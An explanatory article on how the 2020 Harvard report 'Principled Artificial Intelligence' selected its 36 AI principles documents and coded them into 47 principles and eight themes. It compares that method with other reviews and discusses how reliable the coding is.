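# How the "Principled Artificial Intelligence" report chose and coded its 36 documents

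## What the report compares and how it came about

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten and colleagues, compares 36 documents in which companies, governments and other bodies set out principles for artificial intelligence (AI). It was a project of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research center at Harvard University. The five authors noted which of 47 ideas each document contained, sorted those ideas into eight groups and drew the result as a large wheel-shaped chart. Readers have downloaded the paper more than 30,000 times from SSRN, an online repository of research papers.

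"Principled Artificial Intelligence" uses the term "principles document" for a text about how people ought to develop, deploy and govern AI in general, even if its issuer calls it guidelines, a charter, a declaration or a recommendation. The 36 documents make up the corpus. A principle is one of the 47 items on the report's list, such as the "right to erasure", a person's right to have an organization delete data about them. The principles are grouped into eight themes, and the right to erasure belongs to the theme of Privacy.

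Few such documents existed before 2017. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a study from ETH Zurich, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena searched widely for AI ethics guidelines and found 84, of which 88 percent had come out after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The researchers connect the increase with public fears that AI would take people's jobs, help malicious actors, escape accountability or spread bias. Governments and international bodies responded by appointing expert committees, often to draft a policy document. Professional associations, campaign groups and companies that relied on AI wrote their own documents.

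Jobin and colleagues thought organizations wrote AI principles out of self-interest as well as a need for guidance, since writing them lets an organization shape AI ethics to suit its own priorities. Critics suspected companies in particular of using principles to recast social problems as technical ones, or to avoid regulation altogether. Counting what the documents contain cannot show whether the critics were right, because a company can use the same words whether its promises are sincere or tactical.

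### Two documents from the corpus

Google wrote its principles under pressure from employees, who protested after news came out that the company was helping the US military analyze drone footage. Google promised guidelines, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, worked on them with the founders and other senior managers, as 9to5Google (2018) reported when Pichai announced the principles on June 7, 2018.

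In that text Google set seven objectives for its AI: to benefit society, to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, to be safe, to be accountable to people, to protect privacy by design, to meet high scientific standards, and to be available only for uses that fit the other six. It also named four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

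The report also compares the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy states. The OECD convened more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and elsewhere, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. An OECD committee turned their work into a draft, which the organization's council adopted at ministerial level on May 22, 2019, as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *In Principle and in Practice* (2020) notes that one of the experts was Ryan Budish, an assistant research director at the center and therefore a colleague of the report's authors.

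The Recommendation has two halves. In the first, the OECD asks everyone with an active part in building or running AI systems to promote five principles:

- growth that includes everyone, people's well-being and sustainability
- "human-centred values and fairness"
- openness about AI systems and explanations of their results
- systems that are safe, secure and robust
- accountability of the people and organizations involved

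The second half consists of five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for changes in the labor market. None of this is legally binding, but the OECD describes its recommendations as a political commitment and expects the states that sign up to do their best to carry them out.

Google made promises about its own conduct and ruled some things out, while the OECD made recommendations to others, mainly governments, and banned nothing. Both kinds of audience were common at the time. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, 24 were addressed to the issuer's own members, employees or similar circle, and 27 to several groups at once. The Harvard authors checked every text in their corpus against the same list of 47 principles, so a company's promise and a recommendation to governments can receive the same mark.

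The issuers also use the word "principle" differently, usually for a numbered point, and those points cover different things in different documents. None of the OECD's five headings mentioned privacy in 2019, but the text under "human-centred values and fairness" listed privacy and data protection among the values that people working with AI should respect. The OECD added privacy to the heading when it revised the Recommendation in 2024. Google's point about accountability also covers explanations and human control, which the Harvard authors place under two other themes. Someone who compared only the headings would find some differences that disappear in the full text, and would miss others. Comparing the documents against a list of smaller items avoids some of these errors.

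### From browser tabs to a published chart

Fjeld, the lead author, was a lecturer at Harvard Law School and assistant director of the Cyberlaw Clinic, which gives free legal help to clients on questions of technology and social justice. In HNMCP's *Convergence, Ep4*, a 2021 podcast from Harvard Law School's negotiation and mediation program, she recalled that she had not been thinking about AI governance until the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab won a grant for a couple of years of intensive research on AI ethics and governance. The grant arrived just as the documents began to pile up in her inbox, and moving from one to the next gave her "some whiplash".

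In early 2018, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, published when the report came out, Fjeld seemed to hear of a new set of principles every other day. She collected them in open browser tabs and printouts, and as she skimmed them she noticed some recurring vocabulary. She could not tell how similar the documents were, or which ones stood apart from the rest, and she wanted "some kind of yardstick".

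Her four co-authors were Nele Achten, Hannah Hilligoss, Adam Nagy and Madhulika Srikumar. Nagy was a project coordinator at the Berkman Klein Center when the report appeared. The SSRN page also lists Hilligoss as affiliated with the Center, and lists both Hilligoss and Srikumar as students at Harvard Law School. It lists Achten at Harvard Law School and as a law student at the University of Exeter. On the podcast, Fjeld said she coded and analyzed the documents with all four "and others", but did not say who did what.

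On June 7, 2019, a year to the day after Google's announcement, Hilligoss (2019) presented a draft of the chart on the Cyberlaw Clinic's blog in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*. She explained that the team wanted to know whether the documents were "wildly divergent" or had enough in common to suggest that norms were emerging. Some issuers framed their principles as ethics while others drew on human rights law, and the team also wanted to know how that choice affected the content.

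The draft covered 32 documents. The researchers had gathered up to 80 data points on each, including its issuer, date, audience and geographical scope, along with details of its principles. All eight themes already had their final names. Hilligoss invited readers to send comments and questions through an online form. She said the final chart, the dataset and a white paper on the team's assumptions, methods and findings would follow that summer.

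The white paper is dated January 15, 2020, and came with the final chart, which covers 36 documents, up from 32 in the draft. In June 2019 Hilligoss wrote that just under half of the documents referred to human rights, which means at most 15 of the 32. In the final report the share was 64 percent, as VentureBeat quoted it in January 2020, or 23 of 36. Even if all four additional documents referred to human rights, the total would only have reached 19. The team must therefore have replaced some of the original documents or judged some of them differently the second time, so figures quoted from the project can differ depending on the version.

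### How to read the wheel

The final chart is a wheel in which the documents are spokes and the themes are rings that cross every spoke. The eight themes are Fairness and Non-discrimination, Privacy, Accountability, Transparency and Explainability, Safety and Security, Professional Responsibility, Human Control of Technology, and Promotion of Human Values. The 36 documents take up only 35 spokes because the OECD shares one with the G20, a forum of large economies. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, the G20's leaders had welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's text.

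A dot may appear where a spoke meets a ring, and its size shows theme coverage, the share of that theme's principles that the document contains. For example, the theme Promotion of Human Values has three principles: people should use AI to benefit society, AI should serve human values and human flourishing, and people should have access to the technology. A document with one of these principles gets a small dot on that ring, a document with two gets a larger one, and a document with all three gets the largest.

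The dot doesn't show how strictly an issuer meant to follow a principle or how much it wrote about it. One sentence on access to technology adds as much to the dot as a chapter would.

A ninth ring separates documents that only mention human rights from those that use international human rights law as their overall framework. Reading inward along a spoke gives a profile of one document, and reading around a ring shows how widely the issuers shared one theme. The second reading comes closest to the yardstick Fjeld had wanted, because gaps and unusually small dots stand out.

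"Principled Artificial Intelligence" finds agreement, at least in outline, among the documents on the wheel. It suggests that the eight themes may form the "normative core" of a principle-based approach to AI ethics and governance, meaning a set of concerns that most issuers now share, even if they add others. This suggestion rests partly on dates. The documents that touched all eight themes tended to be more recent, and the report took this as a sign that the conversation was starting to converge, "at least among the communities responsible for the development of these documents".

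That last qualification matters but is easy to miss, because many readers will read only the abstract, where the authors write more firmly of a "growing consensus" around the eight themes. Even there, they add that the documents differ notably in how they interpret the individual principles. When Fjeld discussed the main findings with the Berkman Klein Center (2020), she likewise highlighted the convergence "around general themes". Two issuers can both write about fairness, and so both appear on that ring, while disagreeing about what fairness requires.

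Fjeld and colleagues give two warnings. First, the dots on the wheel do not rank the documents, because a document with broader coverage is not necessarily better than one with narrower coverage. A short text on a few matters may be exactly what its issuer needed. Second, they call principles "a starting place for governance, not an end". They expect a set of principles on its own to be "gently persuasive" at most. In their view, its effect is likely to depend on the laws, policies, professional practices and everyday routines around it.

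Google's document has since become a good example of the second point. The corpus contains the 2018 text, whose principles the company described that year as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research". In February 2025 Google replaced them with three broad tenets on bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It dropped its vows not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as AFP reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, the company cited global competition for AI leadership and an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. It still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh benefits against risks case by case.

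## Choosing the thirty-six documents

### What counted as a principles document

Fjeld and colleagues looked for texts about AI in general that were normative, meaning that they state what people should do. They did not require a particular definition of AI, so a document qualified if it referred to AI or to a near equivalent, such as "autonomous and intelligent systems", the term the engineers' association IEEE prefers.

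"Principled Artificial Intelligence" excluded reports that describe AI at a particular moment. Its example is the *AI Now 2018 Report*, in which a research institute in New York reviewed that year's events. The exclusion is debatable, since a report can describe a year and also tell people what to do. Jobin and colleagues kept the same report in their own collection because their rule required only that a document express a moral preference for a defined course of action. They cite it among the texts that stress a responsibility to blow the whistle on potential harm.

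A national AI strategy had to state principles to be included. Many governments put their principles inside a longer plan for research funding, skills and industry, and the Berkman Klein Center mentioned such plans when it presented the draft chart in 2019. The strategies of Germany and India stayed in the corpus because they state principles. "Principled Artificial Intelligence" leaves out Finland's 2017 strategy because it does not state any.

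"Principled Artificial Intelligence" also excluded legislation and regulation. Canada's federal government, for example, has a directive on automated decision-making that sets out what its departments must do before software makes or supports an administrative decision. The directive deals with some of the same concerns as a principles document, but departments have to comply whether or not they find the reasoning persuasive. Leaving law out makes the remaining texts more alike, but the wheel then doesn't show whether a government had already moved from principles to binding rules.

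The words "in general" also exclude texts that only call for a single action, such as a petition for one new funding program, and texts about one technology, such as facial recognition. But "Principled Artificial Intelligence" includes documents about a single sector if they deal with AI broadly within it. The corpus contains the Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles for financial firms and the Council of Europe's charter for courts. The line is a little arbitrary, because a charter for courts may apply to fewer systems than a code on facial recognition would.

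The team coded only the relevant pages of long reports. The House of Lords report *AI in the UK*, for example, has more than 180 pages, most of them about other things. Anyone checking the coding of such a report has to start from the same pages, because a wider selection would probably turn up more principles.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, criticize the report's focus on AI proper. They point out that many privacy problems arise during data collection and preparation, and that autonomous weapons are robots, so a study that sets aside data science and robotics misses part of its subject. Jobin and colleagues used a broader rule, accepting documents about "AI or ancillary notions", including a British research council's principles of robotics and a framework for big data analysis. The criticism is fair for anyone who wants to know what people think about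 automated machines in general. The narrower rule has an advantage for a side-by-side chart, though, because a gap on the wheel is less likely to mean that the issuer was writing about something else.

### How the team searched

The researchers used several search engines, combining "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with words such as "principles", "guidelines" and "declaration". They followed citations and asked colleagues around the Berkman Klein Center for recommendations. They also listed organizations that seemed likely to have principles and searched their websites. Academic databases didn't help much because companies and ministries rarely publish their principles in journals.

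A document also had to represent the views of an organization or institution, and its authors had to be relatively senior. If it was a multistakeholder document, written jointly by people from several sectors, it had to involve a broad range of experts. Fjeld and colleagues wanted each document to merit its space on the chart, but they set no threshold for seniority or breadth, so both were judgment calls.

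Some of the documents included are surprising. The team accepted expert reports as government documents if a government had officially published them, so the corpus includes a report on French AI strategy by a mission led by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani. It also includes a list of recommendations that attendees at a New York Times conference drew up and the newspaper published in March 2019. The team counted the list as multistakeholder. A range of people contributed to it, but it's less clear which institution's views it represents.

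"Principled Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges two weaknesses in the search. The team could read documents only in English, Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The researchers also heard of some documents by word of mouth, since principles documents often circulate in newsletters and mailing lists, and this favors issuers that people near Harvard already knew. The first texts they gathered leaned toward the United States and the European Union, which affected both the coding list and the corpus.

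Fjeld and colleagues don't report how many search results they read or how many candidates they rejected. A reader can check whether each of the 36 documents fits the definition, but can't expect to get the same 36 by rerunning the search.

### Why they did not try to find everything

"Principled Artificial Intelligence" uses purposive sampling, which means picking cases deliberately for what they can show. The aim was "maximum variation among influential documents". The authors wanted readers to be able to compare individual texts on a wheel-shaped chart, which would have been unreadable with 200 spokes. Within a manageable number, they wanted documents that varied in type of issuer, content, place and date, and that people in the field were discussing.

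It is hard to choose documents that are both varied and influential, because the best-known ones tend to come from large companies, rich countries and international bodies. A team that wants variety will sometimes have to accept an obscure text. Fjeld and colleagues set no measure of influence, such as a minimum number of citations, and a reader can't tell whether they chose a particular document for its influence or to add variety. They call the result a selection of prominent documents and don't claim that it is complete.

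They left that job to others and pointed to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, an online list that records each document's issuer, country and type, and whether it is a recommendation or a voluntary commitment. The inventory listed 167 documents when Corrêa and colleagues used it as a starting point for their review of 200. Another review, *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, examined 112 documents from 25 countries, all produced between 2016 and the middle of 2019, almost exactly the period the Harvard corpus covers. The reviews used broader definitions, so the figures don't show how many eligible texts the Harvard team left out, but 36 was clearly a small part of what existed.

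Corrêa and colleagues think this matters because less-known documents may raise issues that the prominent ones miss, or offer better tools for putting principles into practice.

Such a sample can show whether different kinds of organizations in different regions share an idea. If companies, ministries and trade unions on three continents all write about privacy, then the concern extends beyond one industry or legal tradition. This inference is stronger the more the documents differ in other ways. It is weaker when issuers copy one another, as the G20 did with the OECD's principles, and issuers are most likely to copy influential documents.

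The team decided how many company documents to include, so the share of companies in the corpus is not evidence of their share of all AI principles. A theme's frequency among the 36 documents also doesn't provide an estimate, with a margin of error, of its frequency among all such documents worldwide.

### The alternative: searching by protocol

Jobin and colleagues set out to map the whole field with a scoping review, in which researchers follow a written search protocol to try to find every eligible document. They adapted the protocol from PRISMA, a standard framework for systematic reviews, and tested it before they began.

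The researchers started with four web pages that collected links to AI guidelines. These led to 68 sources, of which 30 were eligible and 27 remained after they removed duplicates. Next they searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". To keep Google from tailoring the results, they logged out of their accounts, erased their cookies and browsed in private mode. They followed every link in the first 30 results for each phrase, which yielded 10 new documents directly and three more through articles that mentioned them. They then screened the results up to the 200th for each phrase, another 1,020 listings, and found 15 more documents.

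They then checked the eligible documents for references to others and found 17 more. They kept looking for new documents while they analyzed the texts, until April 23, 2019, and added the last 12, which brought the total to 84. More than a third came from citations or late monitoring, so a search engine alone would have missed many of the documents.

Each document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related notion in its title or description, and be written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The researchers did not screen for seniority or prominence.

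Jobin and colleagues also began their coding differently, drawing their categories from the texts rather than starting with a list. One researcher went through the documents and attached a short label, or code, to every relevant passage, producing 3,457 codes. Of these, 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then used the ethics literature to group those 1,180 codes into 13 categories, and merged two of the categories into others.

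The 11 that remained appear in very different numbers of documents:

- transparency in 73 of the 84
- justice and fairness in 68
- non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, and responsibility also in 60
- privacy in 47
- beneficence (doing good) in 41
- freedom and autonomy in 34
- trust in 28
- sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The first five each appeared in more than half, and Jobin and colleagues saw a convergence emerging around them. They also found that issuers disagreed about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to carry them out. On transparency, for example, data protection offices and nonprofits were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Collecting larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but it conflicts with recommendations to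 give people more control over their data.

Because the team tried to include every eligible document, these counts come closer to describing the field than the Harvard percentages can. It is reasonable to say that most of the AI guidelines a thorough search could find in those five languages in spring 2019 mentioned transparency. But the 84 documents are not a random sample either. Jobin and colleagues warn that no scholarly database indexes such documents, that searches for them are harder to repeat than searches for journal articles, and that their results may favor English-language documents.

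Comparing the two lists gives some idea of how much even a careful protocol can leave out. Only 19 of the 36 Harvard documents appear among the 84 that Jobin and colleagues found. Five of the other 17, including the OECD Recommendation, came out after their search ended, but 12 already existed. Language explains the absence of a few of these, such as a Chinese white paper on AI standards. But the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* is also missing, and it is well known and available in English, so the reviewers must have either missed it or judged it ineligible.

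### Who issued the 36, and where

Sorted by actor type, the kind of body behind each document, the corpus looks like this:

| Actor type | Documents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Government | 13 | House of Lords, *AI in the UK* |
| Private sector | 8 | Google's 2018 principles |
| Multistakeholder | 7 | New York Times conference recommendations |
| Civil society | 5 | Toronto Declaration (Amnesty International and Access Now) |
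| Intergovernmental | 3 | OECD Recommendation |
| **Total** | **36** | |

Later summaries don't always reproduce these figures. Corrêa and colleagues list two intergovernmental documents, which brings their total to 35. But they also quote the Harvard finding that 67 percent of the intergovernmental documents referred to human rights, which fits two out of three documents and can't be a share of only two.

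Governments account for 36 percent of the corpus, compared with 21 percent of the documents that Jobin and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from how the two teams categorized documents. The Harvard team counted the European Commission and its expert group as government, while Jobin and colleagues had a separate category for intergovernmental and supranational bodies. They also put nine documents in a category for academic and research institutions, which the Harvard scheme lacks.

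On the chart, 30 of the 36 documents are dated 2018 or 2019. The two oldest, from 2016, are a report from the Obama White House and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies and nonprofits. The documents span about three years, and most are from the last 18 months of that period.

The chart also lists a location for each document. Ten are from the United States, 11 from Europe and five from China. Canada and Japan have two each, and Argentina, Chile, India, Mexico, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have one each.

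The chart's locations need careful reading. It lists a report on AI in Mexico as a Mexican government document, though the British Embassy in Mexico City published it. If it went by the issuer's nationality, Europe would have 12 documents and Mexico none. The chart lists the G20 text as Japanese because Japan hosted the meeting, and the OECD's as French because the organization has its headquarters in Paris. It counts the Toronto Declaration as Canadian, although neither of the groups behind it is particularly Canadian. Jobin and colleagues labeled the declaration "international", along with the IEEE's guidelines, which the Harvard chart assigns to the United States.

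Companies can be just as hard to assign to a country. AlgorithmWatch lists DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, under the United States, while Jobin and colleagues list it under the United Kingdom. Because classifications vary like this, a difference of one or two documents between countries means very little.

The larger gaps are more informative, though they partly reflect who was searching. Jobin and colleagues found no documents from Chinese issuers or South American countries. The Harvard team, which could read Chinese and Spanish, found five from China and one each from Argentina and Chile.

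Neither team found a document from an African country. Fjeld and colleagues say they looked, and that they understood some African states to be working on AI strategies that might contain principles. Both teams could read English and French, which many African governments use, but neither covered Arabic or Portuguese. According to Corrêa and colleagues, AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 167 documents included only two from southern Africa and southern Asia combined, so African documents were probably scarce at the time as well as hard to find. But the same inventory had none from Latin America, where the Harvard team had found three.

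## Coding the texts into 47 principles and eight themes

### Building the list

The team met to check each candidate document against the inclusion criteria. When a document passed, one member took charge of it, found the pages that contained its principles and coded all the text on those pages by hand. Coding meant reading the text and recording which items on a list it contained. The coders had no list at first, so they built one as they read.

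When a coder found a principle that nobody had recorded yet, they added it as a new code, using its title from the document. If it had no title, or the title didn't capture the content, the coder paraphrased the principle. If an identical code already existed, the coder used that.

After coding about twenty documents, Fjeld and colleagues merged close equivalents and arrived at a final list of 47 principles. They then grouped principles into themes if they had similar dictionary meanings, such as fairness and non-discrimination, or if they often appeared together in the documents, such as transparency and explainability. Transparency and explainability are still different things. A bank could publish the full code of its lending software and still be unable to explain to a customer why the software turned down her loan.

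| Theme | Number | Principles |
|---|---:|---|
| Privacy | 8 | Consent; control over the use of data; ability to restrict processing; right to rectification; right to erasure; privacy by design; recommends data protection laws; privacy (other/general) |
| Accountability | 10 | Verifiability and replicability; impact assessments; environmental responsibility; evaluation and auditing requirement; creation of a monitoring body; ability to appeal; remedy for automated decision; liability and legal responsibility; recommends adoption of new regulations; accountability per se |
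| Safety and Security | 4 | Safety; security; security by design; predictability |
| Transparency and Explainability | 8 | Transparency; explainability; open source data and algorithms; open government procurement; right to information; notification when interacting with an AI; notification when AI makes a decision about an individual; regular reporting |
| Fairness and Non-discrimination | 6 | Non-discrimination and the prevention of bias; representative and high quality data; fairness; equality; inclusiveness in impact; inclusiveness in design |
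| Human Control of Technology | 3 | Human review of automated decision; ability to opt out of automated decision; human control of technology (other/general) |
| Professional Responsibility | 5 | Accuracy; responsible design; consideration of long term effects; multistakeholder collaboration; scientific integrity |
| Promotion of Human Values | 3 | Human values and human flourishing; access to technology; leveraged to benefit society |
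| **Total** | **47** | |

The principles vary a lot in kind. Accuracy is a property of a system, rectification (having wrong data about oneself corrected) is something a person can demand, and two of the principles are advice to lawmakers. They also vary in breadth. "Open government procurement" concerns how public bodies buy AI, while "fairness" could cover much of the list. The two "other/general" items are for passages that address a theme's subject but don't match a narrower principle.

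Some principles could have been grouped under a different theme. "Principled Artificial Intelligence" places accuracy under Professional Responsibility, for instance, though an inaccurate medical system is also unsafe. A reader who wants to know how many issuers cared about reliable systems would have to look under both Professional Responsibility and Safety and Security.

### Deciding what counted

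A list like this leaves many borderline cases, and Fjeld and colleagues settled some of them by rule. If a principle had "right" in its name, as with the rights to information, rectification and erasure, a document had to use explicit language of right or obligation to be marked as including it. A document that only encouraged companies to delete old data would not be marked for the right to erasure.

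For "accountability per se", the team required the word "accountability" or "accountable", and found it in 25 of the 36 documents. The other 11 may still address the subject. A document that calls for audits, impact assessments and legal liability is coded for all three under the Accountability theme, even if it uses neither word.

The coders looked for the word "accountability" itself, but they accepted "intelligibility" as a synonym for explainability. That was sensible, because the House of Lords committee whose report is in the corpus preferred "intelligibility" and would otherwise have seemed to ignore the subject. As a result, anyone can check the accountability coding with a text search, but checking the explainability coding takes a reader who knows the synonyms.

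The team also coded only the text of the principles, not any commentary published with it. This is why the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which a coalition called The Public Voice issued in 2018, have no mark under Privacy, even though their explanatory memorandum refers to privacy laws. The result is still a little odd, because one of the twelve guidelines prohibits secret profiling, and many readers would call that a privacy rule.

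### A passage from the OECD

The OECD Recommendation shows how these rules work on an actual text. Its principle 1.3 has the heading "Transparency and explainability". In the 2019 version, the OECD asks the people and organizations behind AI systems to provide meaningful information, suited to the context, for four purposes:

- to give people a general understanding of AI systems
- to make them aware when they are dealing with one, including at work
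- to let those affected by a system understand the outcome
- to let those it has harmed "challenge its outcome", using plain information about the factors and logic behind it

The second purpose has a close match on the list in "notification when interacting with an AI".

The passage about challenging an outcome is harder to code. The team counted it toward "ability to appeal", which belongs to Accountability, so a single OECD principle contributes to two rings of the wheel. They did not count it toward "right to information", even though the person making the challenge is supposed to receive information. The OECD says that organizations "should" provide this information, which is a recommendation and doesn't give anyone a right to it.

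A stricter coder might object that an appeal needs someone to hear it, and the OECD doesn't name a body or a procedure. A more lenient one might mark both principles, arguing that the information people need for a challenge is of little use unless they are entitled to make one. I think both readings are reasonable, which is why I would want the rules in writing.

Anyone repeating the exercise also needs the right version of the OECD principles. AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, records the later revision. In the OECD's current text, the plain information about factors and logic has moved to the point on understanding a result, and organizations need to provide it only "where feasible and useful". The point on challenging a result now covers only information that makes a challenge possible.

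### Why the list hardly changed afterwards

Once Fjeld and colleagues had a list of principles, they kept it nearly fixed and fitted later documents into it. They did this partly because adding a principle to a theme would shrink the chart's dots for documents that don't mention it. If they had added a fourth principle to Human Control of Technology, for example, a document that mentioned only the three existing ones would have dropped from 100 percent to 75. Someone would also have had to reread every coded document to look for the new principle.

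Japan's government published seven principles in 2019, including one on fair competition. It wanted markets to stay open to new businesses, and it didn't want a country or company with most of the world's AI resources to use that position to collect data unfairly. None of the report's 47 principles deals with competition, so the team coded this one as "access to technology".

The two ideas overlap, since both concern who benefits from AI. But a government could give every citizen free access to an AI system and still leave the whole market to one company. The wheel doesn't show that Japan had raised the issue of market power. Because the early texts were mostly American and European, ideas from elsewhere were more likely to be found after the list was fixed. Jobin and colleagues ran less risk of leaving such ideas out because they settled their categories last.

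Some readers objected to placing environmental responsibility under Accountability, but the team left it there. One argument for this is that the people who build a system should answer for the energy and materials it uses. But an issuer may also write about the environment because it wants AI to help fight climate change, which seems closer to using AI to benefit society, a principle under Promotion of Human Values. Moving environmental responsibility would have left Accountability with nine principles and given Promotion of Human Values a fourth, changing dots on both rings.

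The team moved predictability into Safety and Security and renamed "right to appeal" as "ability to appeal". Under the old name, the rule about explicit rights would have applied, and the OECD's passage on challenging an outcome would probably not have qualified.

Fjeld and colleagues call their scheme "partial and subjective" and offer it as one heuristic among others for making sense of the documents. This is a fair answer to someone who would have put the environment elsewhere, because a grouping can be useful without being the only reasonable one. They also explain their grouping well enough for a reader to disagree with it.

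### Would other coders get the same marks?

The list's subjectivity is a less satisfying answer to the separate question of whether the coders applied it correctly, because people can use a subjective list consistently. For example, a team may choose to put environmental responsibility under Accountability, but whether a given document mentions the environment is much less subjective.

Checking 36 documents for 47 principles takes 1,692 yes-or-no decisions. If the coders got one in twenty wrong, about 85 decisions would be wrong. Fjeld and colleagues describe one coder per document and give no figure for inter-coder agreement, which is how often people coding the same text separately reach the same result. Readers can't tell whether the actual error rate was higher or lower than one in twenty.

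The simplest measure of agreement is a percentage, but this can look impressive for rare principles, because two coders who almost never mark an item will agree on nearly every document. Researchers often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each find a principle in 9 of the 36 documents and agree on 32 of the 36, an observed agreement of 89 percent. By chance alone, they would both mark a document about 6 percent of the time and both leave it unmarked about 56 percent of the time, for a total of 62.5 percent agreement. Kappa is then about 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

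Having one coder per document is also a problem for a chart meant for comparison. If one team member coded more generously than another, that person's documents would get larger dots, which would look like a difference between issuers. Team discussions may have reduced this problem, and the public draft gave issuers and other readers a chance to point out mistakes, but neither shows how many mistakes remained.

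The dataset would let outsiders check the coding themselves. Hilligoss had promised it for the summer of 2019, but in the white paper the authors instead invite readers to request it. The team probably never released it, since the publication page from Fjeld and colleagues mentions the paper and the chart but no dataset, and there seems to be no public copy on GitHub or Dataverse, a research data repository.

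Without the data, a reader can't tell from a dot which of a theme's principles a document contains. "Principled Artificial Intelligence" quotes documents when it discusses each principle, so a reader can check those cases. To check the rest, a reader would have to code the documents again, and would have no complete set of the original marks to compare with the new ones.

### How a 2026 study checked its coding

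Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) did a similar task with far more text in *Ethics by Configuration*. They studied which ethical principles appeared in 40,079 files of standing instructions that programmers give to AI coding agents, which are programs that write and change software. The files came from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers used the eight AI ethics principles that the Australian government published in 2019, each with a short definition, rather than deriving a list from the files.

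There were too many files for people to read, so the researchers used two language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They split the files into 229,816 sections and asked each model whether each section concerned ethics and, if so, which principles applied. The models also had to quote the words that supported each answer. These quotations provide more evidence than a dot on a wheel chart.

Three of the researchers then annotated 1,055 files by hand, deliberately including 381 that neither model had flagged in a first run. With the original instructions, the models found 86 percent of the relevant files in the main test sample. But flagged files made up a much larger share of the sample than of the full collection. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that the models had found only 35 percent of all relevant files. When they added examples of borderline cases to the instructions,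 the estimate rose to about 90 percent, but the share of flagged files that were relevant fell from 97 percent to about 86 percent.

This kind of error is easy to overlook in hand coding too. A reader can find marks that the team should not have given by checking the quotations in the Harvard report, but would have to reread the unmarked documents to find marks that the team missed.

Gao and colleagues also measured how well the human annotators agreed with each other. Two of them separately judged whether 93 files concerned ethics and reached a kappa of 0.81. On 120 cases where they judged whether a section matched a particular principle, kappa was 0.72. They disagreed on some cases even though they had worked on the same project and had short written definitions to refer to. The Harvard coders had to distinguish 47 principles, some of them similar, so it would be surprising if they had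 agreed on everything.

The models' accuracy also varied by principle. The researchers measured it with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model flags irrelevant cases or misses relevant ones. With the final instructions, the models scored 0.89 overall, 0.96 for accountability and only 0.68 for human-centred values. These scores are somewhat inflated because they leave out principles that both models missed. Vague principles on the Harvard list, such as "responsible design", may likewise be harder to code than concrete ones such as "right to erasure", and a single figure for the whole list would not show this difference.

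Most of the human checking in this study also relied on one person per item. Each of the 962 files in the main test sample had a single annotator, and one researcher judged 606 of the 726 matches between sections and principles. But Gao and colleagues added a smaller shared set that showed how much the annotators differed. The Harvard team could have done this with little effort, since a second person coding just six of the documents would have produced 282 decisions to compare.

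However, better checking does not fix a list that fits its texts poorly. The Australian definition of fairness covers unfair discrimination, but none of the 93 files that the researchers read closely under fairness dealt with discrimination or bias. Those files were mostly about translating software and making it usable for people with disabilities. Under transparency, most of the files that dealt with crediting AI required the agent to disclose its part in the work, while some forbade any mention of it. A count of topics treats these opposite instructions alike because both concern the same principle.

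The Australian scheme also divides its principles differently. It groups the environment with human and social wellbeing, makes the ability to challenge a decision a separate principle, and includes human oversight in accountability. Gao and colleagues found accountability in 20.6 percent of the files, more than any other principle. In the files they read closely, it most often meant that a person had to approve what the agent did. Much of that would probably count as human control on the Harvard list.

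## What the percentages measure and how far they hold

### One principle is enough

The most quoted figures from "Principled Artificial Intelligence" measure theme prevalence, the share of documents that contain at least one principle from a theme. Every document contained at least one fairness principle, and no theme appeared in fewer than 69 percent of them.

| Theme | Principles on the list | Documents with at least one | Prevalence | Benchmark |
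|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fairness and Non-discrimination | 6 | 36 | 100% | 93% |
| Privacy | 8 | 35 | 97% | 97% |
| Accountability | 10 | 35 | 97% | 99% |
| Transparency and Explainability | 8 | 34 | 94% | 97% |
| Safety and Security | 4 | 29 | 81% | 83% |
| Professional Responsibility | 5 | 28 | 78% | 89% |
| Human Control of Technology | 3 | 25 | 69% | 74% |
| Promotion of Human Values | 3 | 25 | 69% | 74% |

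Each document is worth 2.8 percentage points, so the top four themes are at most two documents apart. Only the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* lacks a Privacy mark, though it prohibits secret profiling. If the team had counted that prohibition as a privacy principle, Privacy would have tied with Fairness at 100 percent.

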